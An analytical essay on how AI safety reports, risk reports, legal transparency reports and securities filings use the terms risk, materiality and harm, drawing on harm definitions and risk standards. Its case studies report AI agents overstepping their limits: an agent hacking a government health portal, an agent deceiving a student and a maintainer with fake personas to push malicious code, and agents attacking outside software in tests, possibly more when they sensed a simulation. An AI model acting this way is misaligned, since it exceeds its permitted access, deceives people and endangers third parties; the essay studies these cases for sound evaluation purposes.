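# Risk, materiality and harm in AI safety evaluation reports

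## The reports, their readers and the words they share

In AI safety evaluation reports, companies that build advanced AI models describe how they tested a model, what dangers they found and what they did about them. Three terms recur in these reports. Harm is damage that people, organisations, society or the environment actually suffer. Risk combines how likely a bad outcome is with how bad it would be, but the word alone does not specify who would be affected. Materiality is the test of whether a matter is significant enough to a stated audience that a company must report it. The same company may write about the same models for safety researchers, regulators and potential shareholders, and it uses much the same vocabulary for all of them.

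A developer is a company that trains a model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave under set conditions. If the results are worrying, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, put a filter in front of it, restrict who can use it, or guard the model's files against theft. What the developer then writes down depends a good deal on who it expects to read it.

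### Five kinds of document

Most people in the field read the system card first, because a developer publishes it with a new model. The developer's own staff write it, reporting test results and describing the safeguards. Most readers are researchers, journalists and businesses choosing a model, but the company also uses the findings to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. Much of a card is measurement, but the conclusion can depend on opinion. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It also admitted that confidently ruling out that it had was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

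In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance what it will do if one of its models turns out to be dangerous, so that staff do not have to improvise under the pressure of a launch. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. The readers include employees who must apply the framework and outsiders who want commitments they can hold the company to. Frameworks differ in how firmly they bind the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from the more ambitious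 measures it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to those measures unilaterally.

Anthropic added a periodic risk report to its policy in February 2026. The report appears every three to six months, rather than with each release, and covers all the company's public models and some that only its own staff use. The in-house experts who draft it must combine capabilities, threats and safeguards into an overall assessment of risk, and explain whether they think the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees who can elect most of the directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, the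 board and the trust must also approve the report.

Outsiders read a public version with some redactions. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A few outsiders have also formally reviewed sections. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition's section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because Anthropic had used a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August edition's section on models that might act against their developer's intentions. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although they state that it redacted nothing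 and that they changed none of their conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency that still relies largely on self-reporting. That seems right, because the May review shows that a good reader can find flaws in the argument from the text, but checking the underlying facts takes access that these reviewers did not have.

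California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, the law's term for the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report must include the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way for users to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that the law currently covers five to eight companies. A developer that already includes the required information in a system card has met the requirement, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

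The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Unlike customers, the officials who read them have to decide whether the company has complied and whether there is a danger the state should prepare for.

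The securities filing has a commercial purpose. A company that wants to offer shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and its executives prepare it with lawyers and banks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. On the cover, the company tells readers to consider the "risk factors" before buying its stock. These fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by the rocket company SpaceX. Readers acted on the filing within weeks, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the share sale of 19 November raised more than $81 billion.

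Anthropic included the worst possibilities in its S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the passages tend to end by warning that the event in question could "adversely affect our business". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi, who usually analyzes system cards, thought the company was playing the danger down to sound like a normal firm.

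### From a capability to a cost

Suppose a pharmacy company licenses a model and puts it on its website as a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The pharmacy company is then the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use in a product or service. (Developer and deployer can be the same firm, as when Anthropic runs its own chatbot, Claude.)

The capability is that the model can state a dose for almost any drug, fluently and confidently. A hazard is a property or situation that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Here, the hazard is that the model sometimes misplaces a decimal point when the patient is a small child. The event occurs when a father asks about a fever medicine, gets a figure ten times too high and measures out that dose. The harm is the liver damage that puts his daughter in hospital after she swallows it. The developer faces a cost only months later,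 when the family sues, newspapers report the story and the pharmacy company cancels its contract.

The daughter never used the chatbot, but she is one of the affected people, those who bear the harm from a system whether or not they use it. The example is plausible, since The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* refers to cases in which AI systems convinced people to take wrong and fatal medical advice.

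A wrong answer may lead to no harm, because the developer might train the model to refuse questions about children's doses, or the father might check the label before he pours. Harm may cost the developer nothing if the hospital never asks where the figure came from, or if the contract leaves the pharmacy company to pay. The developer can also face costs when its own models have done no harm. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* quotes Anthropic telling investors that manipulative behaviour by its models could bring litigation and reputational damage "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm". Anthropic also warned, Boston 25 News noted, that a serious accident with another company's AI could hurt its business. A reader therefore cannot work out how badly anyone was hurt from the developer's costs, or the costs from the harm.

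Writers of the five documents usually stop at different links.

| Document | Where its writers usually stop | What a reader might learn about the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Hazard | How often the model gave a wrong dose in a test, if the developer ran one |
| Safety framework | Capability | Nothing, because a single overdose is far from a catastrophe |
| Periodic risk report | Harm, as an estimate, for catastrophes only | Nothing, for the same reason |
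| Report required by law | Possible catastrophic harm, in summary | Whether the intended uses and restrictions cover medical advice |
| Securities filing | Cost to the developer | That errors could lead to lawsuits and lost customers |

Companies have harm in mind when they set the thresholds in a safety framework. METR describes how they work from threat models, which are plausible routes by which a model could bring about a catastrophe. Once the thresholds are in place, though, companies strengthen safeguards mostly in response to findings about what the model can do.

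The periodic risk report comes closest to addressing harm to other people. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, for example, that the "expected harm" from known misalignment is low. Such claims are forecasts about disasters that have not happened. They do not cover the girl with liver damage, because the Anthropic policy behind the report deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage rules and research on social effects.

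So in a case like hers, a reader could read all five documents, learn how often the model erred in testing and how a lawsuit might affect revenue, and still not find out whether the chatbot had injured anyone. There are exceptions. According to NDTV, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that in one case a model had read a person's private information. SB 53 also separately lets developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

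Corporate disclosures rarely include the findings of AI safety evaluation reports. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), a review of formal reporting by fifty large companies, found that some mentioned having published model or system cards but did not report the cards' findings.

### One sentence, two readers

The documents use some of the same words in different senses, which makes their differences harder to see. Anthropic's safety policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, and a footnote adds that Anthropic deals separately with the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53. The meaning of "material" varies more. In securities law, it concerns what matters to an investor. In the safety policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether its redactions are "material" to their disagreements with the report.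 On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic explains that as a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, it must weigh stockholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct". Each use is reasonable in its own document, but a reader who assumes that the word means the same thing in another document will misread it.

With "risk" the meaning can turn right round. Here are two invented sentences about the dosing chatbot:

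- "We have switched off dosing answers until we fix the errors, and this poses a significant risk."
- "We have left dosing answers on while we fix the errors, and this poses a significant risk."

An investor would immediately understand the first statement to mean that pharmacy companies may take their business elsewhere. A patient needs to hear the second, that another child may get ten times the right dose. Both statements end with the same words, but if the pharmacy companies leave, patients are protected and the investor may lose money. Real filings contain risks of the first sort. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", though withdrawing a model would help anyone it was hurting.

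Risk, materiality and harm need separate definitions because readers who confuse them can misjudge a report. A regulator who uses a company's possible losses to measure public danger will miss the injuries that nobody sues over. An investor who reads a capability result as a forecast of harm may sell because of a hazard that the safeguards already contain.

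## What counts as harm to others

Something harms a person when it sets back their interests, a definition that goes back to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person's interests are the things they have a stake in, such as their health, money, privacy and reputation. A setback leaves them worse off than some point of comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. "Others" means everyone except the developer, including the companies that deploy its models.

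### Worse off than what?

One baseline is how the person was before the event, and another is how they would have been without the system. For the girl with liver damage, the two are the same, because her liver was healthy that morning and would have stayed healthy if her father had read the label. Even a small change to the story would make them differ.

She is worse off than she was that morning, so by the first baseline the chatbot's answer harmed her. But if her father would have guessed an even higher dose without the chatbot, the answer did her some good by the second baseline. In another case, a boy has an infection and his mother asks the chatbot whether he needs a doctor. It tells her to wait. He is just as ill afterwards as he was before she asked, so a before-and-after comparison shows no setback. But if she would otherwise have taken him to a clinic, the answer left him ill for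 an extra week. Before-and-after comparisons miss most harms in which something good fails to happen, such as a missed diagnosis or a bank's refusal of a loan it should have granted.

The second baseline is usually more useful in a safety report because readers want to know what difference the system made. But "without the system" is vague. The father might have phoned a nurse, or he might have opened a rival chatbot with the same fault. If the rival would have given him the same wrong figure, a strict reading leads to the absurd conclusion that neither chatbot harmed his daughter.

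Hoffmann and Frase (2023) avoid this problem by asking about the system's behaviour. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, their framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, requires that the harm "would not have occurred without the behavior of the AI". If the same chatbot had not given the wrong answer, the girl would have received the right dose. This test works well for a single injury, but judging whether the product leaves children safer overall requires comparing it with whatever parents would use instead. A chatbot can injure one child and still be safer than the phone line it replaced, so a report has to state which comparison it is making.

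### Incidents and hazards

The most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drafted them after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be any of four kinds:

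- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. If an AI system misplaces a decimal point in a girl's medicine dose, the error is a hazard until she swallows the medicine, when it becomes an incident. If her father notices the mistake before she takes the medicine, the near miss is still a hazard. They also define a serious incident, which includes any death, and a disaster, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope. They leave it to each jurisdiction to decide how severe harm must be to count as "serious".

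The OECD's notes on its definition of an incident broaden it considerably. An incident can happen before anyone uses a model, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training on proprietary material. Harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. Read literally, the notes would count a foolish chatbot answer as an incident even if it embarrassed only the company that built the chatbot. Anyone using the definition to count harm to others therefore has to exclude the developer's own losses.

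CSET's framework applies a stricter causal test, which requires a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to the damage. It isn't enough that the AI was part of a larger system that hurt someone. But the framework uses the word "harm" more loosely. Hoffmann and Frase apply the term "AI harm" both to a "harm event", where harm definitely occurred, and to a "harm issue", where it did not occur but reasonably could have. Perset and Aranda similarly use "harm" in an annex as an umbrella term for potential and actual harm. Both schemes label the two separately, so a careful reader can still distinguish them, but a single total of "AI harms" might include many cases in which no harm occurred.

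### Kinds of harm

Hoffmann and Frase, who drew on CSET's experience of annotating about 100 real incidents, also divide harm into tangible and intangible. An outsider can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm generally can't be seen directly. In their example, a bystander might see a child cry after watching a violent video, but the child could be distressed without crying. They separate the two because people agree much more readily about tangible harm. This makes the data on it cleaner, but a report that included only that data would leave out most psychological harm.

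A single system can cause more than one kind of harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a fraud-detection system, used by the Dutch tax authority, that wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. Households lost their payments and went into debt. The system also accused immigrant families disproportionately, which is a separate harm that full repayment would not have undone.

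Researchers who study the social effects of AI have paid more attention to the second sort of harm. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted the risks of language models into six areas. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of many such schemes, started from a later version of their scheme, partly because researchers cited it so often. The areas in that version are discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from how people interact with the system; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 pieces of computing research and identified five themes: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal harms.

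Five kinds of harm recur in these schemes under various names, and the pharmacy chatbot could cause all of them. The liver damage is a physical harm, and the wages her parents lose while at the hospital are a financial harm. Showing one customer another's prescriptions would harm privacy. Representational harm is damage to how people see a group, or how its members see themselves. The chatbot would cause it by treating questions about painkillers from people with certain names as signs of addiction. Harm to social systems damages something people share. For example, so many bad answers could circulate that parents stop trusting pharmacists as well as chatbots.

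| Scheme | What it brings in that others leave out or play down | What it leaves out or plays down |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Critical infrastructure, breaches of labour law, harm done during a model's development | Stereotypes and poor service that violate no right |
| CSET | Near misses and other potential harm, under the name of harm | Damage with no clear chain back to the AI's behaviour |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Malicious use as an area of its own | AI systems other than language models |
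| Shelby and colleagues | Lost opportunities and worse service for some groups, each as its own theme | Physical injury and infrastructure, neither of which is a theme |

These schemes sometimes mix categories for kinds of harm, such as "discrimination", with categories for how harm comes about, such as "malicious uses". A racist message that someone deliberately generates with a model therefore belongs under both. It is safer for a report to record separately what the harm is and how it came about.

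### Hard cases

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own over many steps) was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient-level records or deleted anything.

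Nobody has found any loss to patients from an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal. That finding comes from OpenAI itself, which had documented the breach by 12 August, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. The government had not detected the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that evidence available at the time showed no broader compromise of the network, and that investigators would also look at why official systems had missed the breach. A developer's records of its own agent ought to be good evidence of what it read, so harm to patients seems unlikely. An entry of "none found" would still leave that possibility open, which an entry of "none" would not.

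Services Australia did suffer a setback, because an intruder read files it had chosen to keep private and its security staff spent days confirming and repairing the flaw. The agency may well be better off for knowing about a flaw that already existed, but the intrusion still happened, so the benefit should be recorded separately and not subtracted from the harm. Under the OECD's definitions, this looks like a modest incident for the agency and a hazard for patients.

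In the next case, by contrast, investigators know what happened, and any disagreement is about whether to call it harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left them connected to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer (the person who decides which changes to accept) to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI said its investigation had not identified any resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a "limited real-world effect".

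For people who use the software this was a near miss, and AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow. But the agent did affect people who dealt with it directly. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, identifies one of them as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who had spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent used two accounts to tell him publicly that he was mistaken. He said their arguments made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He was on the site to build a portfolio after more than 20 rejections for internships, so a public error could have hurt his chances of getting one.

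In the end, it didn't. The effects on Demir and the maintainer were some lost time and an unpleasant spell of doubt, which the OECD definition might just cover as harm to mental health. Calling this "no harm" seems slightly too quick, and calling it "serious harm" would be silly. Deceiving someone also wrongs them even when it does no damage, and the lying is evidence of how the model behaves. A report can record the lying for both reasons without overstating the injury.

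CSET's causal test can show that the agent's behaviour was a cause of the pressure on the maintainer, but not that it was the only cause. The pressure would not have occurred without that behaviour, but it also would not have occurred without open internet access, which AISI had deliberately allowed. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. In some other runs, the agent misbehaved even with proper instructions.

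Harm spread thinly over millions of people is easy to miss. If a chatbot wastes one minute for each of ten million users, they lose about 19 years between them, but nobody files a complaint. Perset and Aranda include a "series of events" in their definition so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Incident databases are less able to capture such harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents one at a time, and its makers acknowledge that this misses diffuse harms such as job losses across an economy.

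Thin harms can also be severe for the few people they affect. Suppose 100 children a year in some country suffer liver damage from fever medicine, and the number rises to 120 after chatbots that give dosing advice become popular, with no other explanation for the increase. The chatbots have injured about 20 children. But if the families no longer have the chat logs, nobody can tell which 20, and the odds are five to one that any given child would have been injured anyway. Someone who checks each case for a clear causal chain could reject all 120 and report no harm. Evaluators can detect this harm only by comparing whole populations, so a report should be able to include harms even when it can't identify the individual victims.

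A harm report should include harm from intentional misuse, even though the person misusing the model is to blame. If a man uses a model to write convincing threats to his former wife, he is to blame for her fear, but the report should record what happened to her and leave blame to the courts. Perset and Aranda likewise count intentional misuse as "use". If he would have written equally frightening letters without the model, the entry should record both that she was harmed and that the model added little to the harm.

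### Is a risk already a harm?

Some philosophers would say that the agent had harmed the users of that open-source project before the maintainer replied. Claire Finkelstein has argued that people have an interest in not being exposed to risk, so whoever exposes them sets that interest back, whatever happens next. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Any sensible person would pay a good deal not to be in her place. On this argument, a situation people would pay to avoid is worse for them to be in, so he made her worse off. John Oberdiek reaches a related view by appealing to freedom. A hidden trap on one of two paths takes a safe route away from a walker, even if she happens to choose the other path.

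The main objection is that the neighbour's life goes exactly as it would have gone if he had stayed at home. She has no wound and feels no fear. She would have paid to avoid the trigger-pull only because it might have killed her, so the risk seems to be bad only because death is bad. And if the gun had fired, it would be strange to list two harms, her death and the one-in-six chance of it. It is also unclear whose odds count, because anyone who could see into the chamber would have known that she was safe. Oberdiek's argument holds up better because the walker does lose an option, though that is usually a much smaller loss than an injury.

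A safety report that counted exposure to risk as harm would be much less useful, whether or not that view is philosophically correct. Every release carries some risk, so every release would count as harming everyone it might have injured. The harm total would rise with the number of users even in a year when nobody was injured. Readers could no longer tell a developer whose safeguards worked from one whose safeguards failed, and the report would count anyone who was actually injured twice, once for the risk and once for the injury.

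The man with the revolver did something terribly wrong, even if we distinguish risk from harm. A report can likewise describe a reckless release as terribly wrong while listing the exposure as a hazard, along with who faced it and whether anyone asked for their consent. Some effects of risk are also harms in the ordinary sense. If the neighbour learns what happened and can't sleep for a month, or pays to move house, those losses belong in the harm column.

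### What a harm entry has to state

An entry needs to state at least who was harmed, what they lost, how much worse off they are and against which baseline, how the system led to the loss, and how certain all of this is. Severity scales can come later, since they are no use without this information. When one event affects several groups, each needs its own entry. The three entries below come from the cases above, and all use what would have happened without the agent's behaviour as the baseline.

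| | Services Australia | Medicare patients | Sinan Can Demir |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Private files read, staff time lost | None found | Time lost, deception, self-doubt |
| How much | At least several days of security work | None known | Slight |
| Causal path | Agent seeking spending data exploited a flaw in the portal | Harm would require access to patient records | Agent in a hacking test used fake accounts to defend its code |
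| How certain | High, since OpenAI reported the breach and the agency confirmed the flaw | Moderate, since it rests on OpenAI's review | High for the messages, which Reuters found in archives; his doubts rest on his own account |

Writers will be most tempted to leave the last row blank. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) notes that, without laws and reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to acknowledge harms publicly, because this can expose them to legal and financial trouble. An entry should therefore name whoever did the checking and state clearly if they all had something to lose by reporting harm.

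## What risk means and whose loss it measures

A harm entry in an AI safety evaluation report describes something that has already happened, but most of the report deals with things that might happen, which its writers call risks. The word "risk" has two official definitions, and two companies following different definitions could write quite different reports about the same chatbot.

### Probability of harm, or uncertainty about objectives

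Both definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical and management standards. ISO wrote one of the definitions with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology.

- In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".
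- In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

Guide 51 is for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, so a lost contract doesn't count. A company that applies it to the dosing chatbot has to ask how likely a child is to get a wrong dose, and how ill that dose would make her.

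The EU has put nearly the same wording into law. Article 3(2) of its AI Act defines risk as the probability that harm will occur, combined with "the severity of that harm", according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. The EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety has a very similar definition, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*.

The AI Act covers more than Guide 51 because it also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. This makes risk harder to calculate. As *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* points out, "risk" implies a quantity, while fundamental rights call for a qualitative view. An evaluator can count wrong doses per thousand answers, but it is much harder to quantify the harm to a customer when the chatbot assumes from her name that she is an addict.

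ISO 31000's definition of risk doesn't mention harm. ISO wrote it for "managing risk faced by organizations", and an organisation sets its own objectives. The pharmacy company's might be to grow online sales, keep its licence and stay within budget. Its list of risks would include a lawsuit, a regulator's inquiry and a bad quarter. The girl with liver damage would appear only as the reason for the lawsuit, and if her family seemed unlikely to sue, the company could leave her out and still follow the definition.

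ISO's notes suggest that this reading is too narrow. ISO (2022) explains in its risk management vocabulary that objectives can concern health, safety or the environment as well as money, and links them to the needs of "all relevant interested parties". ISO 31000 counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder, which would include the girl. A hospital that aimed never to give a child the wrong dose would list dangers to children among its main risks. A broad definition also helps managers, who can use one process for a fire, a currency crash and an unexpectedly successful product, since ISO 31000 counts positive effects as well as negative ones. But the organisation still chooses its objectives and decides which parties are relevant, so ISO 31000 allows it to give a full account of risk to others without requiring it to.

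The choice of definition also affects what counts as treating a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that under ISO 31000 a company can treat a risk by transferring or accepting it, neither of which reduces harm. If the pharmacy company buys insurance against dosing lawsuits, it reduces its own risk, but children are as likely to be harmed as before. The paper therefore takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority for their content.

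ISO 31000 and Guide 51 also differ on harm that a company expects. ISO 31000 defines an effect as a deviation from the expected. Read literally, this means that a company that expects its chatbot to injure 20 children a year, and has set aside money for the claims, faces a risk only because the actual number might differ. Under Guide 51, those 20 injuries are most of the risk. Few risk managers would defend the literal reading, but a company that budgets for its claims can start to treat risk this way without anyone arguing for it.

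Standards writers have long known that the two definitions serve different purposes. ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002) refers readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, sees "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals, and wants standards under the AI Act to focus on individuals. CEN's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Guide 51 is the better starting point for a report about danger to other people, as long as the writer adds harms to privacy, rights and reputation to its list.

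### The NIST list and the GDPR assessment

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, put everyone's losses on one list. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, groups possible harm under three headings:

- Harm to people includes damage to someone's safety, rights or economic opportunities, discrimination against a group, and damage to society, for example to democratic participation.
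- Harm to an organisation includes disruption to its business, financial loss and damage to its reputation.
- Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the natural environment and to connected systems such as supply chains and global finance.

A company that works through all three headings can't easily overlook the girl. But NIST doesn't rank the headings, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The pharmacy company could rate the danger to children as high and the danger to its own sales as low, then publish a single rating of "medium". The framework is a good checklist if the writer reports the results for each heading separately.

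For years, organisations in Europe have had to document risks to other people. Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons". It must describe what it plans to do, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people the data describes, and set out how it will address those risks. Where appropriate, it must also ask those people or their representatives for their views. If its measures would still leave a high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts.

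The organisation writes this assessment itself, but the assessment covers the danger to the people whose data is used. If the pharmacy company wanted to feed customers' prescriptions into its chatbot, it would have to consider what could happen to a woman whose violent husband learned about her contraceptive pills, even if she would never sue and no newspaper would ever find out.

Article 35 of the GDPR shows that companies can routinely assess risks to others, not just their own losses. It is weaker evidence that they assess those risks accurately, because each company assesses its own plans and the GDPR doesn't require it to publish the result. The assessment also covers only risks from using personal data.

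### What a test measures

Once a report specifies whose loss it measures, it also needs the probability of that loss, which evaluations rarely provide. They usually measure a model's capability or its propensity, which is how often it shows a behaviour under stated test conditions.

In December 2026, AISI published the results of a capability test in which it told AI agents to take over part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

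The test conditions favoured the models because AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave them a better starting position than the researchers intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" any security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he also said that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Haigh's two statements are consistent, because a new capability is good evidence that the probability of harm has risen, even when nobody can say what that probability is.

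Propensity matters most when a model does something nobody asked for. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published on 28 September 2026, tested for this by placing models in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available by accident. The researchers had switched off the OpenAI safeguards meant to block hacking. GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the exercise without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Other AI models simulated the results of everything the agents did, so no real software was within reach.

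The 29.2% figure is Astra's rate of misbehaviour in scenarios that the researchers generated with guidance on what was likely to bring the behaviour out. Most situations are less likely to do so, so the figure is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody.

Guide 51 breaks the probability of harm into three elements: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Severity is a fourth thing to find out, and the AISI result mainly bears on one of the four.

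| Element of risk | What the Astra test provides | What a risk estimate still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Nothing, since researchers chose the situations | How many real runs a year resemble the test |
| Hazardous event | 29.2% of runs, in simulation and with safeguards off | The rate on real systems with safeguards on |
| Avoiding or limiting harm | Little, since the people who might have stopped the attack were simulated | How often real people and monitoring systems catch an attack, and how quickly |
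| Severity | Nothing | How many people use the software, and what the attack would do to them |

Exposure alone can reverse the order of the two models. If a company gave Astra 1,000 tasks a year like the ones in the test and gave Sol 10,000, Astra would attempt 292 attacks and Sol 630 at AISI's rates. Sol, the better-behaved model, would be more dangerous in practice because the company used it more. A later calculation could multiply these attempts by their chance of success and the damage each would do, but it would still need a count of the tasks.

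The rate also depends heavily on the conditions. In ten scenarios that had often produced the behaviour, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra did so in 4 of 49 runs. Adding that line changed the rate more than switching from Sol to Astra had in the main test.

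Simulation awareness, where a model notices signs that its surroundings are fake, may have raised the rate, because an agent might attack more freely if it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Souly and colleagues believe this may explain some of Astra's behaviour, though they still find it concerning. A later AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), makes this explanation more plausible. In its simulations, every model except Astra stated more often that the online services were real than that they were simulated. Other features of the test probably lowered the rate. Some runs reached their limit while the agent was still stuck at an earlier stage, so a longer test might have recorded more attacks.

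OpenAI got the opposite ranking from a different test. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, whereas AISI sells neither model. But both findings could be right. A model might behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work but worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem and a way out is visible. The OpenAI figure would then be more useful to a company that wants help with routine programming, and the AISI figure to anyone planning to run hacking tests.

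The AISI result still matters. A score of zero would have been somewhat reassuring, and the still older GPT-5.5 did score zero on a smaller set of scenarios. Mythos 5 had already tried something similar on the real internet in July, so the behaviour isn't confined to simulations. Astra's 29.2% is a good reason to find the missing quantities.

### Residual risk

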